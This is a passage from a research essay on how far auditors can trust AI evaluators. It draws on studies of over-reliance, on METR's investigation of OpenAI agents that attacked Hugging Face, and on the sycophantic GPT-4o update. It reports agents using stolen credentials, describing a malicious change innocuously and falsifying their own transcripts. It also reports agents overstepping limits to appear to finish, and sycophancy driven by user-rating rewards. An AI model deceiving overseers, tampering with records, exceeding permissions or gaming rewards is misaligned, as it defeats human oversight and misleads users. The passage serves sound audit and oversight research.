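Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for the short biographies, which may have given people too little information to decide confidently. However, people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the longer ones (68.4% compared with 63.5%), though they may not have felt more confident.

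For an audit, r may therefore depend on whether the failure is new to the expert as well as to the AI evaluator. A fraud investigator might overrule the evaluator after recognising an unauthorised payment that it had passed, but trust the evaluator when it fails to flag a kind of failure new to both. A study that used only failures familiar to the experts could underestimate how much they over-rely on the evaluator when failures are unfamiliar.

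Liu and colleagues used simple linear classifiers, which are far less capable than current AI evaluators. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer, which could make a mistake more persuasive or easier to spot. The experiments with language models in the previous section did not measure how similar the material was to the model's training data, so they don't show whether the 2021 findings still apply.

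### A working value for r

People who see the AI's output before deciding find a little over half as many of the problems it misses as people working alone do. This ratio, r/u₀, was 0.55 in the mammography pilot and about 0.56 to 0.60 in the study by Shi and colleagues. The estimates from the code reviews are similar if u₀ was about 0.36. Xu and colleagues found no such loss, but they tested only questions on which the AI had low confidence.

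For planning, 0.6 is a reasonable ratio of r to u₀, with a range from 0.5 to 1. Experts working alone find about a quarter of failures, and probably fewer of those an AI evaluator misses, so u₀ might be 0.1 to 0.25. At a ratio of 0.6, r would then be 0.06 to 0.15, a loss of 4 to 10 percentage points on the failures the AI misses. The loss could be much larger for failures that experts easily recognise. If u₀ were 0.7, as it was for the mammography readers, the same ratio would mean a loss of 28 points.

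### Answering before seeing the AI

The most direct way to raise r is to have experts record their own findings before they see the AI's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared people who searched a mammogram before seeing an aid's marks with people who saw both together. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But when the aid had marked a cancer correctly, they missed it 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start. For new failures, the benefit of searching first would outweigh this loss, because an AI evaluator with low coverage rarely flags them correctly.

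People may search less thoroughly the first time if they know an aid will check the case afterwards. The lower miss rate in this experiment suggests any such effect was small, but people who spend weeks on an audit might behave differently.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows what experts do when an AI contradicts a judgement they have already recorded. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong", but not that they had altered any scores.

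The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They noticed 51% of the errors that made a video look too good, which are the closest equivalent to an AI evaluator missing a failure. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that were off by two points on the five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. New failures may be harder to recognise than these errors, because Dong and colleagues kept only errors that experts could verify from the video itself. The 44% is also not an estimate of r, since an expert could reject the AI's score and still give the wrong score.

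The experts gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, and they seldom changed them afterwards, even when the AI was wrong. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Scoring first may have protected their judgements even when they failed to notice the error, but it may also have limited how much they benefited from correct AI scores.

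Where the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those scores. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so Dong and colleagues also measured the gain against other experts' blind scores, and it was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the gain could come from practice, because no group scored the videos twice without AI. The AI did detect at least one clear error that all 12 experts had missed, in a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division.

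An organisation that wants experts to examine a case before seeing the AI's output has to enforce that order. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to study the X-rays before looking at the aid's output, but they still did worse than the group without the aid. Users may also prefer to see the AI's findings first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two versions of an AI tool at the software company WirelessCar, one that reviewed the code at the start and one that developers could consult when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the version that reviewed first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

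Audit software could lock the AI's findings until the expert submits a report. It could also keep every finding in that report, including any the expert later withdrew. Then r could fall below u₀ only if the expert searched less carefully on the first pass. The record would contain more false alarms, but someone else could check the withdrawn findings.

Suppose that, on failures the AI evaluator misses, experts who answer first keep 80% of their unaided detection rate instead of 60%. With u₀ at 0.2, as in the earlier example, this would raise r from 0.12 to 0.16. Assistance would then do harm only if the evaluator flagged less than about 7% of all failures, compared with 13% before. Answering first takes longer, because the expert can't use the AI's findings to decide what to read. If there are too many transcripts for that, experts could examine a random sample first.

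### Evidence, explanations and warnings

Some remedies change what the AI shows rather than when people see it. As the previous section described, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without the AI's verdict. This may help an expert judge passages that the AI evaluator has selected, but it won't help with failures in passages the evaluator left out, which the code-review experiment suggests experts may check less often.

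Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a weaker record. Liu and colleagues let some people change details of a case, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. They were no less likely to agree with wrong predictions than people who saw a fixed explanation. People predicting defendants' behaviour found the interactive version more useful, but they paid more attention to characteristics such as age or race. Auditors' opinions of a tool therefore do not reliably show whether it helps them find failures.

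Strong warnings can reduce over-reliance on a detection aid. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about an aid's benefits or drawbacks before they started had no effect on over-reliance, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced it. A further experiment with rarer cancers gave a similar result. However, a general warning doesn't help an auditor decide which of the evaluator's clean results to doubt. It could also make auditors distrust the evaluator's correct flags, which would lower k.

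People can be told the AI's error rates. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* found that radiologists took a detection aid's false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram, but not when it cleared one. That is reasonable, because the false-alarm rate is little help in judging a cleared case. An auditor reviewing a case the evaluator has passed needs to know how often the evaluator misses failures, and nobody has measured that for a new kind of failure.

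Dratsch has suggested other safeguards, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiology society that publishes *Radiology*. Showing probabilities helps only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong, and GPT-5-mini was not on the deception items that Xu and colleagues tested. A warning that appears only on unfamiliar cases has a similar problem, because something has to recognise that the case is unfamiliar.

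People can instead decide in advance where to trust the AI. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments, so that the model would act only on comments containing those words. The rules made its reports more precise. When the model had trained on comments from the same community, the model and rules together outperformed either alone. When it had trained on different data, the rules improved its results, but the rules alone did better than the combination.

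The experiment was not designed to find every toxic comment, and comments outside the rules were not examined further. An audit could not ignore the remaining material. Its organisers could list the kinds of failure for which the AI evaluator has a measured detection rate, and accept its reports of no failure only for those. Experts would then search for all other kinds without seeing the evaluator's findings.

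## Evidence from real investigations

A real investigation can show what mistakes an AI-assisted audit makes when the failure is natural and the deadline is real, and which checks expose those mistakes. It can't provide values for c, k, r or u, because nobody has the full list of failures.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a cybersecurity test when many of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside investigators could establish about the agents' conduct. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

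The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the data and the AI analysts, and could remove confidential information from their report. Although the investigators didn't answer to OpenAI, its own model selected most of the material they read, so this was AI-assisted evaluation rather than an independent human audit.

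They delegated the reading because there were about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, plus more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. Even if the average transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and 65,000 hours for all of them. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough for about four transcripts.

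The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, to run agents based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for one pass over 1.3 billion tokens in less than four minutes.

Much of the work consisted of twelve searches, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. The model went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The human investigators read many of the agents' messages themselves, and parts of transcripts, usually ones an AI analyst had pointed out.

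Delegating analysis to AI moved the bottleneck to reading and using the results. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

### Checking the data and the dates

The investigators' most useful check was for missing data. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the search more carefully and traced six. After a larger check, it estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

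OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators already had some of them. With the larger collection, the AI analyst traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. It found the probable author of another six and failed on one. Based on sampling error alone, the true share of messages with an exact or probable match could be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that its data includes a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity.

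Tracing messages shows whether the evidence was in the collection, but not whether anyone understood it. It also can't reveal agents that never wrote to the message board. An AI analyst did the tracing, so false matches could have made the collection look more complete than it was. In the first round, the analyst made the opposite error and missed half of the matches that OpenAI later found.

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. It used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three. The search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which a better analyst would therefore have missed too. Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

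METR's second check was on the timing of agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times cluster together, so the test mostly covered actions with a known time close by, which are easier to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

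The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Ten of the investigators' times were clock readings, which were accurate to within seconds. The other ten were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes. OpenAI's answers are valuable because they came from outside the investigators' method, but there were few of them. Ten accurate estimates out of ten are statistically compatible with large errors in as many as a quarter of similar cases.

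### The errors the investigators caught

Questions about messages and dates have one right answer, but the investigators had no known answers to check against for most of what they asked the AI analysts. They list several errors that they didn't notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

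The analysts' accounts also tended to favor the agents they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocuous description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the investigators had asked to review the episode, made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack.

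In one case that closely resembles the problem of new failures, the general search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this while following up that search, and then searched specifically for tampering. Further analysis of the results identified at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the collection, but still missed several cases that the investigators know of. Coverage evidently rose once somebody could describe the behaviour to the evaluator, but the size of the increase is unknown because nobody knows how many transcripts were falsified.

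Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He also reports that the team learned central parts of the story only on its third visit, and understood many of them only on the last day. The delay was not entirely due to the AI analysts, since the team didn't receive the fuller collection until that visit. Until then, the investigators had thought the name of an important agent referred to a phase of a project.

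The AI analysts could also have deliberately misled the investigators. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR noticed no specific lie but is not confident it would have detected one.

### Two judgements without a control group

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written better calibrated accounts. It also believes that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

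These judgements are compatible because the first is about the quality of the reading and the second is about the amount. A team that can read only four transcripts has about a 25% chance of seeing any of the 7% with falsified entries, however careful it is. More time would help, but twenty people reading full-time for six months would get through only about 30% of the material.

The arithmetic supports the second judgement well. The first judgement is the opinion of three experts who saw the AI's errors but no human attempt at the same work. It covers only the errors they caught. It is most convincing for mistakes that a careful person would rarely make, such as inventing a difference between datasets. It is weaker evidence about overlooked failures, because the peer reviewers who read whole papers without AI also missed most of the planted errors.

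Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests that AI may be becoming too complex for humans to audit directly. The case is stronger evidence that there was too much to read, although the investigators also struggled to interpret individual messages out of context. To test whether people would have understood the events better without AI, a second team would need to work without it on a part of the material small enough to read.

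*How good are slop-vestigators?* comes closer to a comparison. It concerns a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a German wiki. Researchers investigated the wiki and published a report with the data. The benchmark takes 38 findings from that report, all supportable from the logs, and tests how many of them AI models recover. The models had up to two hours and about 3,000 words.

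The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 51.5% on average, although in some runs a weaker model took over partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol came next at 48.6%. These scores are not values for c. Coverage of the findings makes up 70% of each score, and the quality of the summary makes up the rest. Another AI model did the grading, and half-right findings received no credit. The published report served as the answer key, so models also got no credit for anything the researchers had missed.

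Still, the benchmark suggests that AI investigators fall short partly because they have too little time and partly because they misjudge what matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 29% when it had ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points when it could write a longer report, so it had probably left out things it was able to find, which someone reading only the report would not learn about.

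### Where METR had already found AI judgement weak

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without humans knowing, which required assessing what the agents do well and badly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

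The August investigation fits this pattern. The AI analysts helped to reconstruct dates well, a technical problem whose answers are easy to check. Nobody could easily check whether an agent had acted deceptively, because that requires working out what an adversary was trying to do. An auditor could therefore delegate counting and searching to AI with some confidence, but do more of the interpretation themselves.

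METR produced both reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The May report tested agents on projects such as rebuilding software, not on auditing. However, it also found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Reading a thousand transcripts is a hard task too, so an AI analyst's claim to have read them all needs checking.

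### An update that passed its tests

In the Hugging Face case, everyone knew that something had gone wrong. OpenAI had no such warning in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

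OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product in real use, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

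OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and concluded that its testers had sensed a problem its measurements missed.

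The A/B test was misleading, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. OpenAI believes this addition probably contributed to the sycophancy. When training and testing reward the same thing, a model that learns to exploit the reward also does better on the test.

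OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it. However, the tests did not cover sycophancy.

The testers did not detect the failure under the strict scoring rule of *AuditBench*, though some of them did under a looser rule. The case is weak evidence for independent human audit under either rule, because they worked for the developer, OpenAI, which doesn't state whether the testers had seen the test results or whether AI graded any of the offline evaluations.

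We also can't tell from one correct hunch how often such hunches are wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that models often seem weird during development and that the cause can be very hard to find. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers sense something off in 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the sound ones. Only 23% of their warnings would then be correct, and a company that acted on all of them would hold back more than three sound updates for every bad one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year but had not published how its testers felt about each.

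Instead of blocking the release, OpenAI could have investigated the testers' hunch by asking them for the conversations that bothered them and turning those into a quick test. It has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals, even when the measurements look good.

### A checking procedure for AI-assisted audits

An auditor who must delegate most of the reading can still find out how far to trust the result. Before analyzing the transcripts, the auditor should draw random records from a separate source, as METR did with the messages, and check whether the collection contains the matching transcripts. This check should come early, because METR's investigators got a nearly complete collection only for their last two days.

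People should then read a random sample before they see any AI findings about it. The sample can be made up of whole transcripts if they are short, but for transcripts of a million tokens it has to be made up of passages, each long enough to make sense alone. If METR's team had reserved 40 of its 216 hours for this, it could have read about 200 passages of 3,000 words. If a failure were visible in 1.5% of passages, a sample of 200 would very probably include at least one. But if readers noticed only one such failure in four, it would have to be visible in about 6% of passages for them to be as likely to notice at least one.

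Random reading can therefore miss rare failures, and its main value is in raising new questions. In an essay on the Hugging Face investigation, Sloan writes that a person reading documents thinks of questions beyond the original ones, while an AI only answers the questions it was given. Investigators can then use AI to search the whole collection for each new question, which is how METR's team got from a few falsified entries to 96 transcripts.

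Every search also needs some tests with known answers. The auditor can mix in cases that people have already confirmed, without telling the AI analyst which they are, and see whether it reports them. METR's team could tell that its search for tampering was incomplete because it knew of cases the search had missed. To test for invented findings, the auditor can give the analyst two copies of the same dataset, with the records in a different order, and ask how they differ. Any difference in content that it reports is false. Comparing the number of records supplied with the number in the results would expose the kind of omission that spoiled METR's early chart. These tests don't show how the analyst handles a failure that nobody has thought of, but an analyst that fails them is unlikely to do better on such a failure.

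For the most important conclusions, a second analyst of a different kind should read the original passage without seeing the first analyst's account. Another copy of the same model is a poor choice, as the review of the stolen credentials suggests. A model from another developer is better. In the wiki benchmark, OpenAI's models were much less likely than others to attribute the agents to an AI company, so a panel of only OpenAI models could easily have agreed on an incomplete account. They did much the same when the logs named Anthropic instead, so loyalty to their own developer is an unlikely explanation. A person is better still, because a person is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the first model. If several people are available, one could argue that the agent's conduct was worse than the summary suggests.

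Finally, the auditor should log every correction, with the original claim, who or what exposed the error, and how long it went unnoticed. METR describes its errors candidly but doesn't report how many claims it checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. An auditor who checks 50 randomly chosen claims and finds three wrong can report an error rate of 6%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 17%. The auditor should separately count claims checked because they looked suspicious, since those are more likely to be wrong.

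The log should also include testers' hunches. If OpenAI's testers had recorded what felt off about each update, and someone had later noted whether a problem emerged, the company would have known how much to trust those hunches.

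## Building a set of failures with known answers

Building a test set with known answers is laborious but straightforward when the failures are familiar. It is harder when the failures must be new to the AI evaluator, because designers can only plant failures they have imagined, and the evaluator's training data may already describe any of them. Using a language model to invent the failures makes the problem worse, because the model learned from much the same text as the evaluator.

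*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert errors into research papers, then tested how well five models, including those two, could find them. It used papers that first appeared after January 2025, too late for most of the models to have been trained on them, but the kinds of error were not necessarily new. GPT-5 did best but found only 39% of the errors in ten guesses, so a failure can be hard for an AI system to find without being new to it.

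### Four ways to get unfamiliar failures

The easiest method is to keep every example of one family of failures out of the AI evaluator's fine-tuning, prompts and validation cases, then test the evaluator on that family. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a small language model to recognise violations of safety and permission rules in code. Its miss rate on these violations fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploits a loophole in the task instead of solving it rose from 49% to 86%. A developer who validated this evaluator only on the family it was trained on would have expected it to miss almost nothing.

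A test set needs sound cases alongside the held-out families of failures, because without them an evaluator that flags nearly everything would seem to generalise very well. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on sycophancy, it missed few failures in almost every family, but its false-alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%.

The weakness of holding out a family of failures is that nobody outside the developer can remove it from a commercial model's general training. The small model had probably been trained on text about loopholes before Yang and colleagues began. The method therefore tests only whether an evaluator can go beyond its task-specific training and instructions.

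Incidents discovered after the developer has finalized the AI evaluator's training and prompts give stronger evidence of novelty. An evaluator finalized in June 2026 could not have learned from the July attack on Hugging Face if it cannot search the web. However, researchers have to wait for such incidents, and there are few of them. A recent incident can also be of a familiar type, such as password theft. Published cutoff dates are not fully reliable either. Xi and colleagues note that developers don't guarantee that later stages of training exclude newer material.

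Separate teams can also plant failures, which must be kept secret from the experts and the people running the evaluator. The teams need to see the evaluator's prompts so that they can avoid the failures described there. This method can produce as many failures as the budget allows, though good ones take a lot of work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of five datasets of correct and flawed answers, with expert notes on the errors. For one dataset, GPT-4 drafted 198 flawed answers to difficult science questions, and experts changed 165 of them, often to make the errors subtler.

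Planted failures can also differ from natural ones in ways that help an evaluator. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model wrote contradictions into papers. People who checked 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. This poor fit could make the errors easier to spot, and all the AI review systems tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. A set of only planted failures may therefore overstate AI coverage (c). The teams should also vary how they plant failures, because *AuditBench* found that the method used to plant a behaviour changes how hard it is to find.

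Natural failures avoid these problems, but someone has to find them without using the evaluator under test and confirm them with other evidence, such as a server log, a failed test or a customer's complaint. Xi and colleagues describe how hard this is with research papers, where withdrawal notes often don't specify the error. One team that paid for human annotation collected 91 errors from 83 papers. Failures without visible consequences are also less likely to be confirmed by later evidence, so the set will contain few of them.

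*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding natural failures that nobody has described. The tool looks for behaviour that is common in one group of runs and absent from comparable groups, such as other models doing the same task. People then decide whether the unusual behaviour is a problem. Zhong and colleagues estimate that this reduces the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. However, a failure that every model shares would not stand out. Failures that software can pick out may also be easier for an AI evaluator to detect, so some of the natural failures should come from complaints or from people reading runs at random.

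### Checking that a failure is new to the AI evaluator

Someone should first check whether the evaluator's prompts, scoring rubrics, examples or validation cases describe the failure, even under another name. A prompt can include a benchmark's error categories. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) compares several evaluators on TRAIL, a benchmark of errors in agents' traces. The competing evaluators' prompts listed TRAIL's error categories, but the prompts for the paper's proposed framework did not. The same failure could therefore be described to one evaluator but not to another.

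The next check is whether the underlying model can produce the failure without a hint. The designer describes only the setting, for example an agent that pays invoices, because hinting at the failure would make the answers useless. The designer then asks the model several times for 50 ways in which the agent could go wrong, and a person looks for the failure in the lists. If it appears, the model can already describe it, although it might still overlook it in a transcript. If it doesn't appear, that is only weak evidence that the failure is new to the model, since a model can describe many failures it doesn't list.

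The last check compares the evaluator's detection rate on the supposedly new failures with its rate on familiar ones of similar length, severity and visibility. A drop is hard to interpret without testing unaided experts on the same failures. Suppose the evaluator detects 80% of familiar failures and 40% of the new ones. If the experts' rate stays near 30% on both, the new failures are probably unfamiliar to the evaluator. If the experts' rate also halves, the new failures may simply be harder to see. If the evaluator's rate doesn't drop, the evaluator may work well on new failures, or the failures may not have been new. Because this comparison can't establish which failures count as new, the designer should settle that from the first two checks before running the evaluator on the set.

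If we skip these checks and define a new failure as one that the AI evaluator missed, c is zero by definition and assisted detection equals residual detection (r). People who see an AI's output rarely find more of its misses than people working alone, so independent human audit will almost always do at least as well as assisted evaluation, however good the evaluator is. Using only natural failures that people had already noticed also favours people.

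Choosing cases because the AI missed them also brings in more cases that contain no real failure. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested whether language models can tell a sound plan for a machine learning experiment from a copy with one flaw edited in. Human reviewers later judged the flaw real and serious in 93% of the pairs that at least two of three leading models had got right, but in only 66% of the pairs that all three had got wrong. In about a third of the pairs that all three got wrong, the models' answers may therefore have been reasonable.

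A failure that one model misses may not be new to other models. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 medical questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. Almost all the later models they tested judged those answers better than a single clinician did.

### Keeping AI suggestions out of the answer key

Adjudicators, the experts who decide which cases contain a failure, must not see the AI evaluator's findings while deciding. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing an AI's suggestions affects people's labels. Crowdworkers used a fixed list of themes to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked alone, while other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could accept or ignore. The study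 had 410 participants, including those in repeat experiments with another model and another set of conversations.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's using F1, which combines precision with the share of correct labels found and is 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels among people who worked alone and more than 80% among those who saw them. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from being applied to 4 excerpts to 19.

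The people with suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. They were crowdworkers on a subjective task, so the effect could be smaller for experts judging clear failures. However, *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators also moved towards a model's labels when they could see them, and their agreement rose from 43.9% to 71.5%.

*FindTheFlaws* may have the same problem. Its clinicians had access to GPT-4's answers when they gave their own. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned them that the model did poorly on this set. After the warning, the one clinician who answered all the questions agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, showed no such change. The questions before and after the warning were also different,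 so the warning may not explain the whole shift.

If an answer key is biased towards the AI evaluator, it omits failures that the evaluator missed, which makes c look higher than it is. A key made by adjudicators who had read the human auditors' reports could similarly be biased towards those auditors. The adjudicators should therefore see neither group's reports until the key is final.

### Two procedures for adjudication

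Ebadian and colleagues had reviewers check the planted flaws in two stages. Each reviewer first saw the original plan and the altered one in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder plan or marked the comparison as unclear. The reviewer then learned which plan contained the flaw, read a description of it, and judged the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid. The reviewers had graduate-level training in machine learning and checked 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair.

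| Choice before the reveal | Pairs | Judged valid after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 123 | 93% |
| The plan with the planted flaw | 73 | 63% |
| Unclear | 14 | 43% |

The sample overrepresented difficult pairs. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's 1,858 pairs are valid (95% confidence interval, 81% to 91%). When reviewers rejected a flaw, they usually did so because they considered the altered plan a legitimate alternative. Auditors could similarly disagree about whether an agent needed to make a check it skipped.

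The blind choice provides independent evidence that the answer key is right, unlike a verdict given after the reviewer has read the description of the flaw. Reviewers favoured the flawed plan in 73 blind choices, and in 46 of those cases they gave a verdict of "valid" after reading the description. Some may have recognised a flaw they had overlooked, and others may have deferred to the description. A designer could test for deference by adding harmless edits, describing each as a flaw with equal confidence, and counting how often reviewers accept the description.

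Having a second adjudicator for each case is a safer way to remove errors from the answer key than keeping only the pairs that reviewers judged correctly before the reveal. Keeping only those pairs would make the key cleaner, but it would also remove the failures that experts have trouble seeing, which would make human audit look better than it is.

*FindTheFlaws* shows how to use two experts. Two programmers separately judged whether the program in each of its 650 programming problems was correct. They had to support "incorrect" with a test the program failed, and "correct" with four tests it passed. They read AI-written arguments for and against the program only after giving these verdicts. A university lecturer with a PhD in computer science decided the 32 cases where the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label. Recchia and colleagues dropped two problems because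 the right output depended on the software running the program.

Recchia and colleagues handled disagreement differently in a dataset of AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. Experts checked every sentence, and the researchers labelled a sentence ambiguous and left it out of the tests if only one expert objected to it. That removed 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%. In surgery, both reviewers objected to only 56% of the sentences that at least one had flagged. Some of the other flagged sentences were presumably correct, but others may have contained real errors that one expert missed. Excluding all these disputed sentences makes experts look more reliable, so a comparison with human audit should send them to a third adjudicator, as Recchia and colleagues did with the programs.

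### Omissions, sound cases and unexpected findings

The set should include omissions as well as misstatements and wrong actions, because some omissions appear to be especially hard for AI evaluators to detect. Deleting a sentence from a transcript is an easy way to create an omission, but it can leave a record that makes no sense. Telling the agent to repeat the task without the step gives a more natural record, but the instruction has to be hidden from the evaluators. Adjudicators then have to confirm that the step was necessary and that a reader could tell it was missing. Ebadian and colleagues apply a similar rule, including a flaw only if a reader can detect it without consulting the source paper.

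Measuring false alarms also requires a sound case for every failure. Yang and colleagues pair each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a sound response to the same request, so an evaluator can't succeed just by recognising risky topics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes using one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each. The 12 errors cover every combination of four types and three levels of severity, and spreading them over three copies keeps each copy closer to a typical paper. The sound copies in an audit set should also contain harmless edits, or traces of editing could reveal which copy has the failure.

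A supposedly sound case may still contain a real failure. Litvak, for example, did not check the original psychology papers for existing errors. Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers partly to reduce the risk of penalising a model for reporting a genuine error.

Once both groups have finished, adjudicators can judge the reported failures that aren't in the key. Someone should first rewrite these reports in a uniform style and remove any sign of who made them. A confirmed failure should count for everyone who reported it and against everyone who missed it. The results for these extra failures should stay separate from the main results, because they include only failures that someone reported, and a group that writes more reports will add more failures.

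The designer also has to decide what counts as finding a planted failure. Ebadian and colleagues give full credit only if a model identifies the altered part of the plan, how it changed, and why the change is a flaw. They have separate categories for noticing the right part for the wrong reason and for finding a different, genuine flaw. In one *FindTheFlaws* test, experts recognised 92% of the flawed arguments about programs, but their descriptions of the error matched the answer key only 60% of the time. Both rates are worth reporting because a vague warning can still lead someone to investigate.

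A language model can do this matching cheaply, but its decisions need checking. Ebadian and colleagues took 80 answers that their AI judge had marked below full credit and gave them to two other models. One agreed with 76 of the judge's decisions and the other with 57. People who don't know which group wrote a report should therefore check at least a sample of the model's decisions, including some that gave no credit.

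### A worked specification

Suppose a company wants to test an AI evaluator on transcripts from an office agent that sends emails, edits files and makes payments. Each case is a passage of about 3,000 words that makes sense on its own. The company freezes the evaluator's model version and prompts before anyone assembles the set of cases, and turns off the evaluator's web search.

| Part of the set | Source | Cases | Kinds of failure |
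|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | New examples of failures that the evaluator's prompt describes | 40 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar, held out | Known families absent from its prompts and validation cases | 20 | 4 |
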